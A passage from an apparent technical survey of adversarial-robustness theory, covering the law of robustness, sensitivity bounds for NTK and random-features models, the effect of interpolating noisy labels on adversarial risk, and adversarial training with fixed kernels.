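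The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying the classifier's score by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, a classifier that fits the training labels too well has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. If p is close to n, the distance is of order 1/√d, as it is for a random network. Keeping the distance constant again requires p of order nd. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

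### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). They considered n random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with random labels of ±1. They conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever its Lipschitz activation function. Such a network has p ≈ md parameters, so this rate matches √(nd/p). Under the conjecture, fitting the data smoothly takes about one neuron per example, although about one neuron per d examples is enough to fit them at all.

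One neuron per example is enough. The network

f(x) = Σᵢ 10yᵢ · max(xᵢ · x − 0.9, 0)

gives each training input its own neuron, which is inactive at all other training inputs. At xᵢ, the neuron contributes 10yᵢ · 0.1 = yᵢ, and the Lipschitz constant on the sphere is 10. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also trained networks of two sizes on random data. The largest gradient they found stayed roughly constant with n neurons and grew in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons. A second conjecture states that suitable networks achieve the rate √(n/m) at every width between these extremes.

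Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved the lower bound for bounded weights, and the universal law covers weights of polynomial size. This restriction matters because the proof relies on counting the functions a network can produce, and unlimited weights could in principle allow far more of them. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the restriction is necessary for three-layer networks by constructing some with enormous weights that violate the law.

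*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) removed the restriction for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Its bound matches the conjectured one up to a logarithmic factor. The proof relies on how a ReLU neuron bends the network's function along a hyperplane. At a typical point of that hyperplane, no other neuron bends the function, so nothing can cancel the bend. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at such a point, which limits the size of each bend however large the weights are. Shmalo can therefore count the functions directly instead of the weight settings.

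By the same argument, duplicate neurons do not help, because the bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes. The argument does not extend to smooth activations in general, because two neurons with very large, opposite weights can combine into a slowly varying function. Shmalo leaves open both that case and whether the logarithm is needed.

Shmalo's theorem changes little for kernel-regime models. Their weights stay near initialization, so the universal law already covered them. The theorem matters more for networks whose weights move far, because it shows that the law applies to small two-layer ReLU networks even when their weights are very large. Like the earlier results, it is a lower bound, so it does not show that a sufficiently wide network will be robust after training.

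### Infinite width does not guarantee robustness

In the infinite-width limit, p is infinite and √(nd/p) is zero, so the universal law puts no restriction on kernel regression with the limiting NTK. Dohmatob (2021) proved in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* that this model can still be very sensitive. Dohmatob measured sensitivity by the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the unit sphere. This measures vulnerability at typical inputs better than the Lipschitz constant, which can be large because of a single steep spot that almost no input comes near.

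If an infinitely wide random features or NTK model with n < d fits noisy labels well below the noise level, this gradient is at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for activations including ReLU and tanh. The same bound applies to random features models whose width is proportional to d.

The kernel of the two-layer ReLU network, Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − angle/(2π)) x · x′, shows where the √n comes from. Suppose that the n training inputs have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. The kernel matrix is then ½I, so the prediction is f(z) = Σᵢ 2yᵢ Θ(z, xᵢ). Now take a test input z that is perpendicular to all of them. A quarter of the neurons are active on both z and xᵢ, so the gradient of Θ(z, xᵢ) with respect to z is xᵢ/4. The gradient of the prediction is

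∇f(z) = ½ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

which has length ½√n. With 400 training inputs, the length is 10. Each training input adds a slope in its own direction, even though it has nothing in common with z, and an attacker can use all n slopes at once.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value |u| removes this effect. The derivative of |u| is +1 or −1, so the kernel becomes (1 − 2 · angle/π) x · x′. The first factor is zero when the angle is 90 degrees, and the gradient at z vanishes. Dohmatob's infinite-width theorem does not cover the absolute value because it requires a kernel with a nonzero slope at perpendicular inputs.

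For finite-width NTK models with m neurons, where m is proportional to d, Dohmatob's lower bound is of order √(n/m). This matches the universal law and falls as the network gets wider, unlike the bound for infinite width. The two results are compatible because a lower bound can be far below the true value. For the same reason, the finite-width bound does not show that wider models become less sensitive.

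Adding parameters can even make a model more sensitive over some range of sizes. In one experiment with 50 input dimensions and 40 neurons, the NTK model had 2,000 parameters, and Dohmatob varied the number of examples from 20 to 3,020. The gradient peaked sharply at about 2,000 examples, as many as there were parameters. At this point the model can only just fit the data, and the peak probably comes from a nearly singular kernel matrix. A model with too few parameters to fit its data would pass through this peak as it grew. A ridge penalty reduced the gradient and removed the peak.

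### Why random features stay sensitive at any width

Bombari and colleagues settled the question for random features models that have many more parameters than the universal law requires. The model is again f(x) = φ(Vx) · θ, with k random features. The inputs have length √d and mean zero, and the fixed matrix V has Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. The labels are yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where g is the true function and the noise eᵢ has variance σ². Their result requires the width k to be much larger than both n and d, and n to be much smaller than d^1.5.

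At the minimum-norm interpolant, the gradient at a test input z is linear in the labels:

∇f(z) = A(z)Y.

The d × n matrix A(z) depends on the inputs and V but not on the labels. The proof bounds the size of this matrix from below in three steps.

**Noise gives a lower bound on the sensitivity.** The gradient is the sum of a signal part, A(z)g(X), and a noise part, A(z)e. The noise is independent of everything else, so on average it cannot cancel the signal part. Averaged over the noise, the squared length of the gradient is

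‖A(z)g(X)‖² + σ²‖A(z)‖²_F,

where ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Bombari and colleagues show that the sensitivity S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖ is at least (σ/2)‖z‖ · ‖A(z)‖_F with high probability. This removes the labels from the problem.

**The kernel separates from the test input.** A(z) is the product of two matrices. One is the inverse of the n × n kernel matrix K, and the other has the gradient of the kernel value K(z, xᵢ) as its i-th column. The features of different inputs have a large average in common, which would distort the estimates, so Bombari and colleagues subtract it from the training features. The second matrix then becomes what they call the interaction matrix, I(z). Up to a small correction,

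‖A(z)‖_F ≥ ‖I(z)‖_F / μ_max,

where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix. If there are at least as many examples as dimensions, μ_max is at most of order kn/d.

**The interaction matrix is large.** Its Frobenius norm is close to a²k√(n/d), where a is the average of the derivative φ′(ρ) over a standard Gaussian variable ρ. Since a is also the slope of the best linear fit to φ on Gaussian inputs, each random feature contains a linear part equal to a times the corresponding entry of Vx. The linear parts of the features of z and xᵢ contribute a²zᵀVᵀVxᵢ to the kernel. Since VᵀV is close to (k/d) times the identity matrix, the gradient of this term with respect to z is about a²(k/d)xᵢ, which has length a²k/√d. These gradients form the n columns of the matrix, giving a norm of about a²k√(n/d).

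Putting the steps together for a fixed a and σ gives

S(z) ≥ c · √d · (d/(kn)) · k√(n/d) = c · d/√n.

Adding features doesn't change the bound, because the interaction matrix and the kernel matrix grow in the same proportion and the width k cancels. Since n is less than d^1.5, d exceeds n^(2/3), and d/√n is at least n^(1/6). The sensitivity therefore grows without limit as the dataset grows.

The bound d/√n requires n to be at least about d. With fewer examples, μ_max is of order k, and the same steps give a bound of √n, which agrees with Dohmatob. For 1,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions, d/√n is 25, ignoring constants. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, d/√n is about 14, while n^(1/6) is 6. MNIST has too many examples for the theorem, since 784^1.5 is only about 22,000. Even CIFAR-10 meets the condition on n only if we ignore logarithmic factors.

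### The average slope of the activation

The theorem requires a to be nonzero. Its value is 1/2 for ReLU and its smooth version, softplus, and about 0.6 for tanh. For even functions such as x² and cos(x), positive and negative slopes cancel, so a is zero. The interaction matrix is then much smaller, and the lower bound no longer applies. An even activation therefore removes the known reason for a random features model's vulnerability, but this does not prove that the model is robust.

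Bombari and colleagues compared tanh with x² on Gaussian data with 1,000 dimensions and 400, 800 or 1,600 examples. As they added random features, the sensitivity levelled off with tanh, but was much lower and kept falling with x². They saw a similar difference with two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, and when they compared softplus with cos(x).

The experiments on images matter because the theorem's assumptions do not describe labelled images well. Bombari and colleagues assume that every function with a bounded Lipschitz constant varies only by a constant amount across typical inputs, although the inputs have length √d. Two widely separated clusters, one per class, violate this assumption, because the distance to one cluster has Lipschitz constant 1 but differs greatly between them. The activation's average slope evidently matters even when the assumption does not hold exactly.

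### Why an even activation helps the NTK model

For the NTK, Bombari and colleagues obtained a bound in the opposite direction. Their two-layer network has two halves of k neurons each, with a mirror initialization that makes the initial output zero. Training changes the 2kd first-layer weights, so p = 2kd. The activation φ is even, and its derivative must not change too abruptly, which excludes the absolute value but allows x² and cos(x).

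The gradient at z is again a product, so its length is at most the product of the sizes of its factors. Here the size of a matrix is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The four factors are:

- The length of z, which is √d.
- The interaction between z and the training inputs, which is at most of order (√k + √n)√d · log k.
- The inverse of the kernel matrix, which is at most of order 1/(kd).
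- The length of the label vector Y, which is √n.

Multiplying them gives

S(z) ≤ C · log k · (1 + √(n/k)) · √(n/k).

If n is at most of order k, the bracket is bounded. Since p = 2kd, the ratio n/k equals 2nd/p, and the bound becomes C · log k · √(nd/p) with a different constant C. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate in the universal law. The model becomes insensitive once p is sufficiently larger than nd, so in this case the number of parameters the law requires is also nearly enough.

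The second factor in the list is where the activation matters. If W contains the initial weights of one half, the kernel is

K(z, xᵢ) = 2 (z · xᵢ) (φ′(Wz) · φ′(Wxᵢ)),

where φ′ acts on each neuron separately. By the product rule, one part of its gradient is 2xᵢ multiplied by φ′(Wz) · φ′(Wxᵢ). This inner product is a sum over k neurons. Two independent inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so Wz and Wxᵢ are nearly independent. If φ is even, its derivative is odd and averages to zero, so the k terms have random signs and their sum is only of order √k. If the average slope a is nonzero, the sum is about a²k. Carrying this larger value through the same multiplication gives a bound of order √n when n is less than d, and this bound does not fall with k.

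In the simulations, the NTK model with x² activation kept becoming less sensitive as the number of neurons grew. With tanh, the sensitivity levelled off at a value about ten times as high. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that an even activation may be essential for robustness, but they have not proved that every NTK model without one is sensitive. Their positive result does not apply to the ReLU networks that Tsilivis and Kempe attacked successfully, since ReLU is not even.

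### What the NTK guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that k is at most of order d, and the sensitivity is bounded only if k exceeds n by at least a logarithmic factor. If the constants are about 1, the dataset must therefore have fewer examples than input dimensions. That limit is 784 images for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, whose full training sets have 60,000 and 50,000. Bombari and colleagues describe the limit on k as purely technical and leave wider networks to future work. For the full datasets with k = d, the general bound is of order (n/k) · log k, or about 500 for MNIST and 130 for CIFAR-10, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

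A low sensitivity is also less reassuring here than it seems, because the estimates in the proof limit the prediction as well as its gradient. Up to logarithmic factors, a kernel value between a new input and a training input is at most of order √(kd). The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least of order kd. The prediction at a new input is therefore at most of order

n · √(kd) / (kd) = n/√(kd).

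When n is much smaller than k and k is at most of order d, this is close to zero for any labels of ±1. The model fits its training labels but outputs values near zero elsewhere, like the function made of separate bumps. A small change in the input can reverse the sign of these outputs, so the theorem does not guarantee high robust accuracy.

An even activation removes the harmful linear part, but it also restricts what the model can learn. Replacing x by −x changes the sign of both x and φ′(Wx), and the two changes cancel in the kernel features. The model therefore gives x and −x the same prediction and cannot represent any linear classifier other than a constant, even though a linear signal may be useful for classification. With φ(x) = x², it can represent only quadratic functions.

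Bombari and colleagues regard their theorem as a proof, for a slightly different notion of sensitivity, of the second conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, which says that two-layer networks can achieve the rate √(n/m). The theorem concerns sensitivity at a typical test input instead of the steepest slope anywhere on the sphere. For networks with far fewer neurons than examples, its bound is also weaker, of order n/k instead of √(n/k). In 2026, Shmalo still listed the conjecture as open for that range of widths.

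## Does fitting the training data exactly make kernel regression fragile?

Fitting the training data exactly makes kernel regression fragile when the labels are noisy, and stopping training early can prevent this. Hou and colleagues proved both results for the NTK of deep ReLU networks, in regression problems where the input dimension stays fixed as the dataset grows. The fitted function passes through every noisy label, so an attacker who can reach several training inputs only has to move to the one with the largest error. In the very high dimensions of image data, training inputs are usually too far apart for this attack. The theorems for that case rely on other mechanisms, and most concern linear models.

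### Adversarial risk

In the regression problem, each label is Y = f\*(X) + ξ, where f\* is the true function and ξ is random noise. The inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]^d, and their density is bounded above and below. The adversarial risk of an estimate f̂ is its expected worst-case squared error when the attacker can move the test input by up to r:

R(f̂) = E [ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f\*(X))² ].

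The expectation averages over training sets and test inputs. When r is zero, the adversarial risk is the ordinary squared error on clean inputs, or clean risk. The definition compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the true value at the original input, so even f\* has a positive adversarial risk. If f\* is linear with slope 1, for example, its risk is about r².

The smoothness of f\* limits how well any method can do. Hou and colleagues measure this smoothness by the Sobolev order s. For a whole number s, the Sobolev space H^s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. The Fourier transform extends the definition to fractional s. Functions with a larger s are smoother and take fewer examples to learn.

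### The best achievable rate

Suppose f\* has a bounded norm in H^s. Hou and colleagues proved that the lowest adversarial risk any method can guarantee is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is the error caused by the attack. It doesn't depend on n, because f\* changes between X and x′ no matter how much data there is. If s is at least 1, a move of length r typically changes f\* by order r, which gives a squared error of order r². Rougher functions, with s below 1, can change by order r^s. A flatter estimate would be less exposed to the attack, but it would also be further from f\*.

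The second term is the error from estimating f\* from n noisy examples, and it would be the same without an attacker. It shrinks as n grows, but slowly if d is large.

Ignoring constants, with d = 3, s = 2 and n = 10,000, the estimation term is 10,000^(−4/7), or about 0.005. The attack term r² exceeds this when r is above about 0.07. More data lowers the risk for smaller perturbations but barely helps for larger ones.

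The rate is of little use for raw images. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072. With the same s and n, the estimation term is 0.99, so the model would learn almost nothing about a general function of this smoothness from 10,000 examples. The theory can describe image classification only if the images have a much lower effective dimension or f\* is extremely smooth.

### Why stopping early reaches the rate

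The Sobolev space that matches the ReLU NTK has order (d + 1)/2, so for d = 3 it is H², the space in the example. Hou and colleagues proved that the NTK model reaches the best possible rate if s exceeds d/2 and training stops at time

t\* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

They average the loss over the n examples, so their t is n times the product λt in the earlier formula for f_t. In the example, t\* is about 193.

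This choice follows from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The i-th eigenvalue divided by n falls like i^(−(d+1)/d), or i^(−4/3) in three dimensions. By time t, training has fitted the directions whose eigenvalue divided by n is above about 1/t. At t = 193, these are roughly the first 52 of the 10,000 directions. Each fitted direction adds noise of order 1/n to the squared error, for a total of about 52/10,000 = 0.005. The part of f\* in the remaining directions adds at most about 52^(−4/3), which is also about 0.005. Stopping at this time balances the two errors, since longer training fits more of f\* but also more noise.

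A model with low clean risk can still be fragile, because a function can be accurate at most inputs and still have steep spikes. The proof therefore also shows that the Sobolev norm of the early-stopped model stays bounded as n grows. This limits how much the function can change, on average, within a distance r of an input. For s ≥ 1, the squared change is at most of order r², which matches the attack term.

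The stopping time t\* does not depend on r, so up to constant factors the same model is best for clean inputs and for every perturbation size. However, t\* depends on s, which is unknown in practice. Hou and colleagues give a method that adapts to an unknown s with a loss of logarithmic factors, but it uses kernel ridge regression with additional smoothing instead of early stopping.

### Why the interpolant's risk diverges

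For Gaussian noise with variance σ², Hou and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm interpolant, which training reaches at convergence, has an adversarial risk of at least order

σ² log(n r^d)

when n r^d grows without limit. This quantity is proportional to the number of training inputs within a distance r of a typical test input. For a fixed r, the risk therefore diverges as the dataset grows.

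In the example with d = 3 and n = 10,000, a ball of radius 0.072 contains about 16 training inputs if the inputs are uniform. The interpolant equals f\*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ at each of them. The largest of 16 Gaussian errors is typically about 2σ in size, so an attacker who moves to that input causes a squared error of about 4σ². With σ = 1, the squared error is about 4, compared with about 0.01 for the early-stopped model if we again ignore constants. More data puts more training inputs within reach, and the largest of k Gaussian errors grows like σ√(2 log k). This logarithm comes from the Gaussian tail, and if the noise were bounded, the same argument would give a lower bound that levels off.

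This proof uses no property of the NTK except that the final function fits the labels.

### When the damage appears during training

Hou and colleagues also proved that the divergence occurs at finite training times, for every t above n^(6/d + 1). They derived this threshold from the slowest direction of training, which corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. This eigenvalue is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, because nearly identical inputs with different labels are hard to fit. The closest pair among n random inputs is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, but the threshold is higher than this distance suggests because it also covers rare datasets with an even closer pair.

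In the example, the threshold is n³ = 10¹², while the best stopping time is about 193. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) covers part of the range between them. It proves that, for a class of kernels on the sphere that includes ReLU NTKs, the clean risk stays above a fixed multiple of σ² once t exceeds order n^((d+1)/d), which is about 215,000 in the example. The adversarial risk is never lower than the clean risk, so it cannot shrink to zero beyond that time either.

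Experiments show the same pattern. Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK solution over time for synthetic data in one and five dimensions and for a diabetes dataset with ten variables. At perturbation sizes of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the risk first fell and then rose. It rose drastically in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other cases.

The attack on noisy training inputs can explain only the one-dimensional result. With 400 training inputs, the expected number within 0.05 of a typical test input is about 40 in one dimension and below 0.001 in five. The rise in five dimensions probably occurs because the interpolant fits poorly between training inputs, which also raises its clean risk.

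Smoothing the predictions after training was not a reliable substitute for early stopping. Hou and colleagues evaluated the trained model at randomly perturbed copies of each input, discarded the extreme outputs and averaged the rest. This kept the adversarial risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

### An interpolant with low clean risk

Since the NTK interpolant already has a high clean risk in fixed dimension, its fragility could simply be a result of bad predictions. A kernel designed by Haas and colleagues separates the two problems. They add a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel, so that the model can fit noise without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. In the version that Hou and colleagues analyse, the kernel is

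k(x, x′) = Θ(x, x′) + n^(−1/5) · exp(−‖x − x′‖ / n^(−3/d)).

For d = 3 and n = 10,000, the spike is 0.16 high and 0.0001 wide, while neighbouring training inputs are typically about 0.05 apart. The spike therefore adds 0.16 to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the others. A ridge penalty makes the same change, so the coefficients αᵢ are those of kernel ridge regression. At a test input away from the training data, the spikes vanish and the prediction is the ridge prediction. At a training input xᵢ, the spike adds 0.16αᵢ, which is the difference between the label and the ridge prediction.

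The spikes occupy a share of the input space of order n · (n^(−3/d))^d = n^(−2), or 10⁻⁸ in the example. A random test input almost never lands on one, so the clean risk goes to zero as the dataset grows. With a suitable spike height, Haas and colleagues obtained nearly the best possible clean rate. However, an attacker can move the input onto a spike whenever a training input lies within distance r. Hou and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk of this estimator also grows at least like log(n r^d) once t exceeds n^(6/d + 1), so an interpolant can be vulnerable to attack even when its clean risk is low.

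Haas and colleagues also built a network version by adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine function to the ReLU activation. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. It fitted every point with a sharp spike and still predicted well between them. When they kept the learned weights but removed the sine from the activation, the spikes disappeared and a smooth estimate of the signal remained. This estimate does not fit the noisy labels, so the lower bound for interpolants does not apply to it.

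### Interpolation with any method

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, showed that interpolating methods without the spiky kernel can't be robust either when the data are noisy and the dimension is fixed. Their result covers every method whose predictions on the training inputs are all within δ of the labels, including neural networks of any architecture. They measure smoothness by a Hölder condition, which bounds the derivatives everywhere instead of on average.

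For such methods, the best achievable rate has a third term:

average over x of E [ max over ‖xᵢ − x‖ ≤ r of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ],

where (u)₊ is u if u is positive and zero otherwise. This is the squared error an attacker can cause by moving to the noisiest training input nearby, after allowing for the tolerance δ. For Gaussian noise, its size depends on δ:

- If δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(log n), the extra term is negligible. The largest noise value in the whole dataset is also of order √(log n), so a function can meet this tolerance without fitting the noise.
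- If δ is a constant or grows more slowly than a power of log n below 1/2, the risk can fall only more slowly than any power of n, provided r is at least of order n^(−1/d).
- If δ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the extra term is of order n r^d for small perturbations. It stops shrinking once r reaches order n^(−1/d), and grows like log(n r^d) for somewhat larger r.

In the running example, n r^d exceeds the estimation term of 0.005 once r is above about 0.008. Without interpolation, the attack made little difference until r reached about 0.07. At large enough n and fixed r, the interpolant does worse than a model that always predicts zero, whose risk stays bounded because f\* is bounded.

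These are worst-case rates over all functions of the given smoothness, whereas the lower bound of Hou and colleagues holds for each bounded true function separately.

Peng and Yang observed the effect in simulations with one input variable. With 80 examples of the function x³ − x, a local polynomial fit had a clean risk of 0.072, compared with 0.093 for an interpolant designed for low clean risk. When the attacker could move the input by 0.05, the local polynomial's risk rose to 0.158 and the interpolant's to 0.827. For another function and a perturbation of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolant's from 1.233 to 2.246.

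They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under perturbations of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under perturbations was lowest at epoch 20 and the clean error at epoch 30. This difference is compatible with the theory of Hou and colleagues, which gives a single stopping time for both errors but ignores constant factors.

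### When the dimension grows with the dataset

Two random points in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube are about 23 apart, while an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. Even if real images lie closer together than random points, the attacker can rarely move one training image onto another. Theorems for high-dimensional data therefore let d grow with n, and the attacker exploits the slope of the fitted function instead of nearby noisy labels.

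*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression on inputs with a few strong directions and many weak ones. A model that fits the training data exactly can use the weak directions to fit the label noise. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 100,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.0001. The weak part of each input then has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To fit the error ξᵢ in the i-th label, the model adds ξᵢ/10 times the weak part of xᵢ to its weight vector. If the errors have variance σ², fitting all 1,000 adds about 1,000σ²/10 = 100σ² to the squared length of the weight vector.

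On a clean test input, the stored noise contributes a squared error of only 0.0001 · 100σ² = 0.01σ², because the input has little variance in any weak direction. An attacker can move the input along the added weight vector, which has length 10σ. A perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction shifts the prediction by σ, so the squared error is about 100 times as large as on clean inputs. Hao and Zhang proved that, under suitable conditions, the clean risk of the minimum-norm interpolant goes to zero as n grows, while its adversarial risk diverges for any fixed perturbation size.

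They proved a similar result for the NTK model of a two-layer ReLU network. The proof requires far more input dimensions than examples, which rules out the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, and a width much larger than the square of the input dimension. Hou and colleagues also object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about nonlinear kernels than Hou and colleagues' fixed-dimension result.

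A ridge penalty does not always solve the problem in high dimensions. Hao and Zhang showed that if the input variances and the true coefficients decay slowly enough, then for every penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the clean risk exceeds the interpolant's by a factor that grows without limit. In fixed dimension, this trade-off does not arise for the NTK model, because early stopping improves both risks.

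### Interpolation without label noise

Hao and Zhang attribute the divergence to label noise. In a noiseless linear problem, the minimum-norm interpolant's weight vector is the projection of the true weight vector θ\* onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so its slope is never larger than that of the true function.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, nevertheless found that regularization helps in this case. They studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the ratio d/n approaches a constant. The attacker may only use perturbations perpendicular to θ\*, so the true value never changes. If θ\* has length 1, a is the model's error along θ\*, and b is the length of its weight vector perpendicular to θ\*, the robust risk under a budget ε is

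a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √(8ε²b²(a² + b²)/π).

The attack makes the perpendicular part b count more than the error a. A ridge penalty shrinks the whole weight vector, which increases a but reduces b. Without an attack, the two errors count equally and, in the noiseless case, the best penalty is zero. If the attack is strong enough, the best penalty is positive and the model no longer fits the data exactly.

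The benefit of a ridge penalty can be modest. With four dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, the formula gives a robust risk of 1.02 for the interpolant and about 0.96 for the best ridge penalty. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1, so the interpolant is slightly worse than no model at all, but its risk does not diverge. Donhauser and colleagues' finding that another model can do better is compatible with Hao and Zhang's remark that noiseless interpolation is robust, because that remark concerns whether the risk stays bounded.

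Donhauser and colleagues also found that stopping training early improved the robust accuracy of shallow networks that tell 1 from 3 on a cleaned version of MNIST. Their proof requires an explicit formula for the best attack, so it does not extend directly to nonlinear kernels.

| Result | Model | Input dimension | Label noise | Clean risk of the interpolant | Adversarial risk of the interpolant |
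|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | ReLU NTK | fixed | yes | does not vanish | diverges |
| Hou and colleagues | spiky kernel | fixed | yes | vanishes | diverges |
| Peng and Yang | any interpolating method | fixed | yes | can vanish at the best rate | diverges |
| Hao and Zhang | linear, two-layer NTK | grows | yes | vanishes | diverges |
| Donhauser and colleagues | linear | proportional to n | not needed | does not vanish | bounded, but a ridge penalty can lower it |

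### From regression to classification

A diverging squared error does not imply a matching rise in classification errors, because each classification is only right or wrong. In fixed dimension, noisy labels can still let an attacker fool an interpolating classifier on most inputs. Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong at random and the attacker can reach 16 training inputs of the same true class as the test input. The classifier reproduces every training label, so the attack succeeds if at least one of the 16 is mislabeled, which has probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With five times as much data, about 80 training inputs are within reach and the probability rises to 98%.

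In high dimensions, a classifier can fit wrong labels and remain robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied data from a mixture of two classes. They proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can have nearly optimal adversarial risk under moderate perturbations, despite fitting noisy training data. In this setting, a classifier can fit a wrong label without producing a large error around many test inputs. Some kernel classifiers that nearly interpolate image data have also been fairly robust in experiments.

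For classifiers on fixed features, the effect of adding features also depends on which attacks are counted. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) analyses a model in which the classifier's inputs are features computed from hidden variables, much as in a random features model. It distinguishes the total error under attack from the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes the prediction without changing the true score. Adding features can reduce the total error while making some inputs more vulnerable, and these trends can reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large.

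## What can adversarial training achieve when the kernel is fixed?

Adversarial training with a fixed kernel can make a model fit its training data robustly and often improves robustness on new data, but the gains are limited. It changes the weights a kernel model gives its features but not the features themselves. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, trained infinitely wide networks this way. The best of them classified 31% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of 4/255, compared with at most 24% for the same kernels without adversarial training. Adversarially trained random features models can even become less robust as the number of features grows.

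### The min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the function f with the lowest average worst-case loss on the training data. With the squared loss, it minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − yᵢ)².

In practice, an attack such as PGD approximates the maximum before each training step.

A kernel or random features model is linear in its trainable weights, so its squared loss is convex in the weights for any fixed set of perturbations, and so is the maximum loss over all permitted perturbations. Minimizing over the weights would be easy if one could solve the attacker's problem exactly. This is possible for a linear function f(x) = w · x, where the attacker moves along w and the worst-case loss is (|w · x − y| + ε‖w‖)². But a kernel model is generally curved in x, so the attacker's problem can have many local maxima. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence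 Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) points out that robust optimization is NP-hard even for quadratic models if the permitted set of perturbations has flat faces, as an l∞ budget does.

For a small l2 budget, f is nearly linear around each training input, and the worst-case loss is approximately

(|f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖)².

When the kernel is fixed, adversarial training adds a penalty on the slope at each training input. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for how the kernel regression solution initially changes as the attack budget ε rises from zero, which gives an estimate of the effect without running the attacks. They tested it with the two-layer ReLU NTK on samples of 300 MNIST digits, and its error shrank as ε did. The formula requires a nonzero loss gradient at every training input, so it does not apply to a model that fits the data exactly.

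### A convergence guarantee on the training data

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training of a wide ReLU network does nearly as well as the best network close to its initialization. Let B(R) be the set of networks whose weight matrices each lie within R/√m of their initial values, where m is the width. After every gradient step, the algorithm moves the weights back into B(R) if they have left it. Let L_A(W) be the training loss of the network with weights W on the inputs that the training attack A produces against it, and let L\*(W) be its worst-case training loss. For a given tolerance κ, the theorem guarantees that at some step t

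L_A(W_t) ≤ min over W in B(R) of L\*(W) + κ.

With H trained layers, this takes on the order of R²H²/κ² steps and a width of at least order R⁹H¹⁶/κ⁷. For H = 2, R = 1 and κ = 0.1, that width is about 7 × 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors.

The perturbation that an attack finds can jump when the weights change slightly, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply. Gao and colleagues instead treat the attacker as an opponent who chooses a new loss function at every step. Let L_t(W) be the loss of W on the inputs perturbed at step t, and let W\* be the best network in B(R). Near the initialization the network is almost linear in its weights, so L_t is almost convex and

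L_t(W_t) − L_t(W\*) ≤ ∇L_t(W_t) · (W_t − W\*).

A gradient step of size α changes the squared distance to W\* by −2α∇L_t(W_t) · (W_t − W\*) + α²‖∇L_t(W_t)‖². This distance cannot fall below zero, so adding up T steps gives

average over t of [L_t(W_t) − L_t(W\*)] ≤ D²/(2αT) + αG²/2,

where D is the initial distance to W\* and G is the largest gradient length. The right-hand side is small for a small α and a large T. Finally, L_t(W\*) is at most L\*(W\*), because perturbations aimed at W_t cannot hurt W\* more than its own worst case does.

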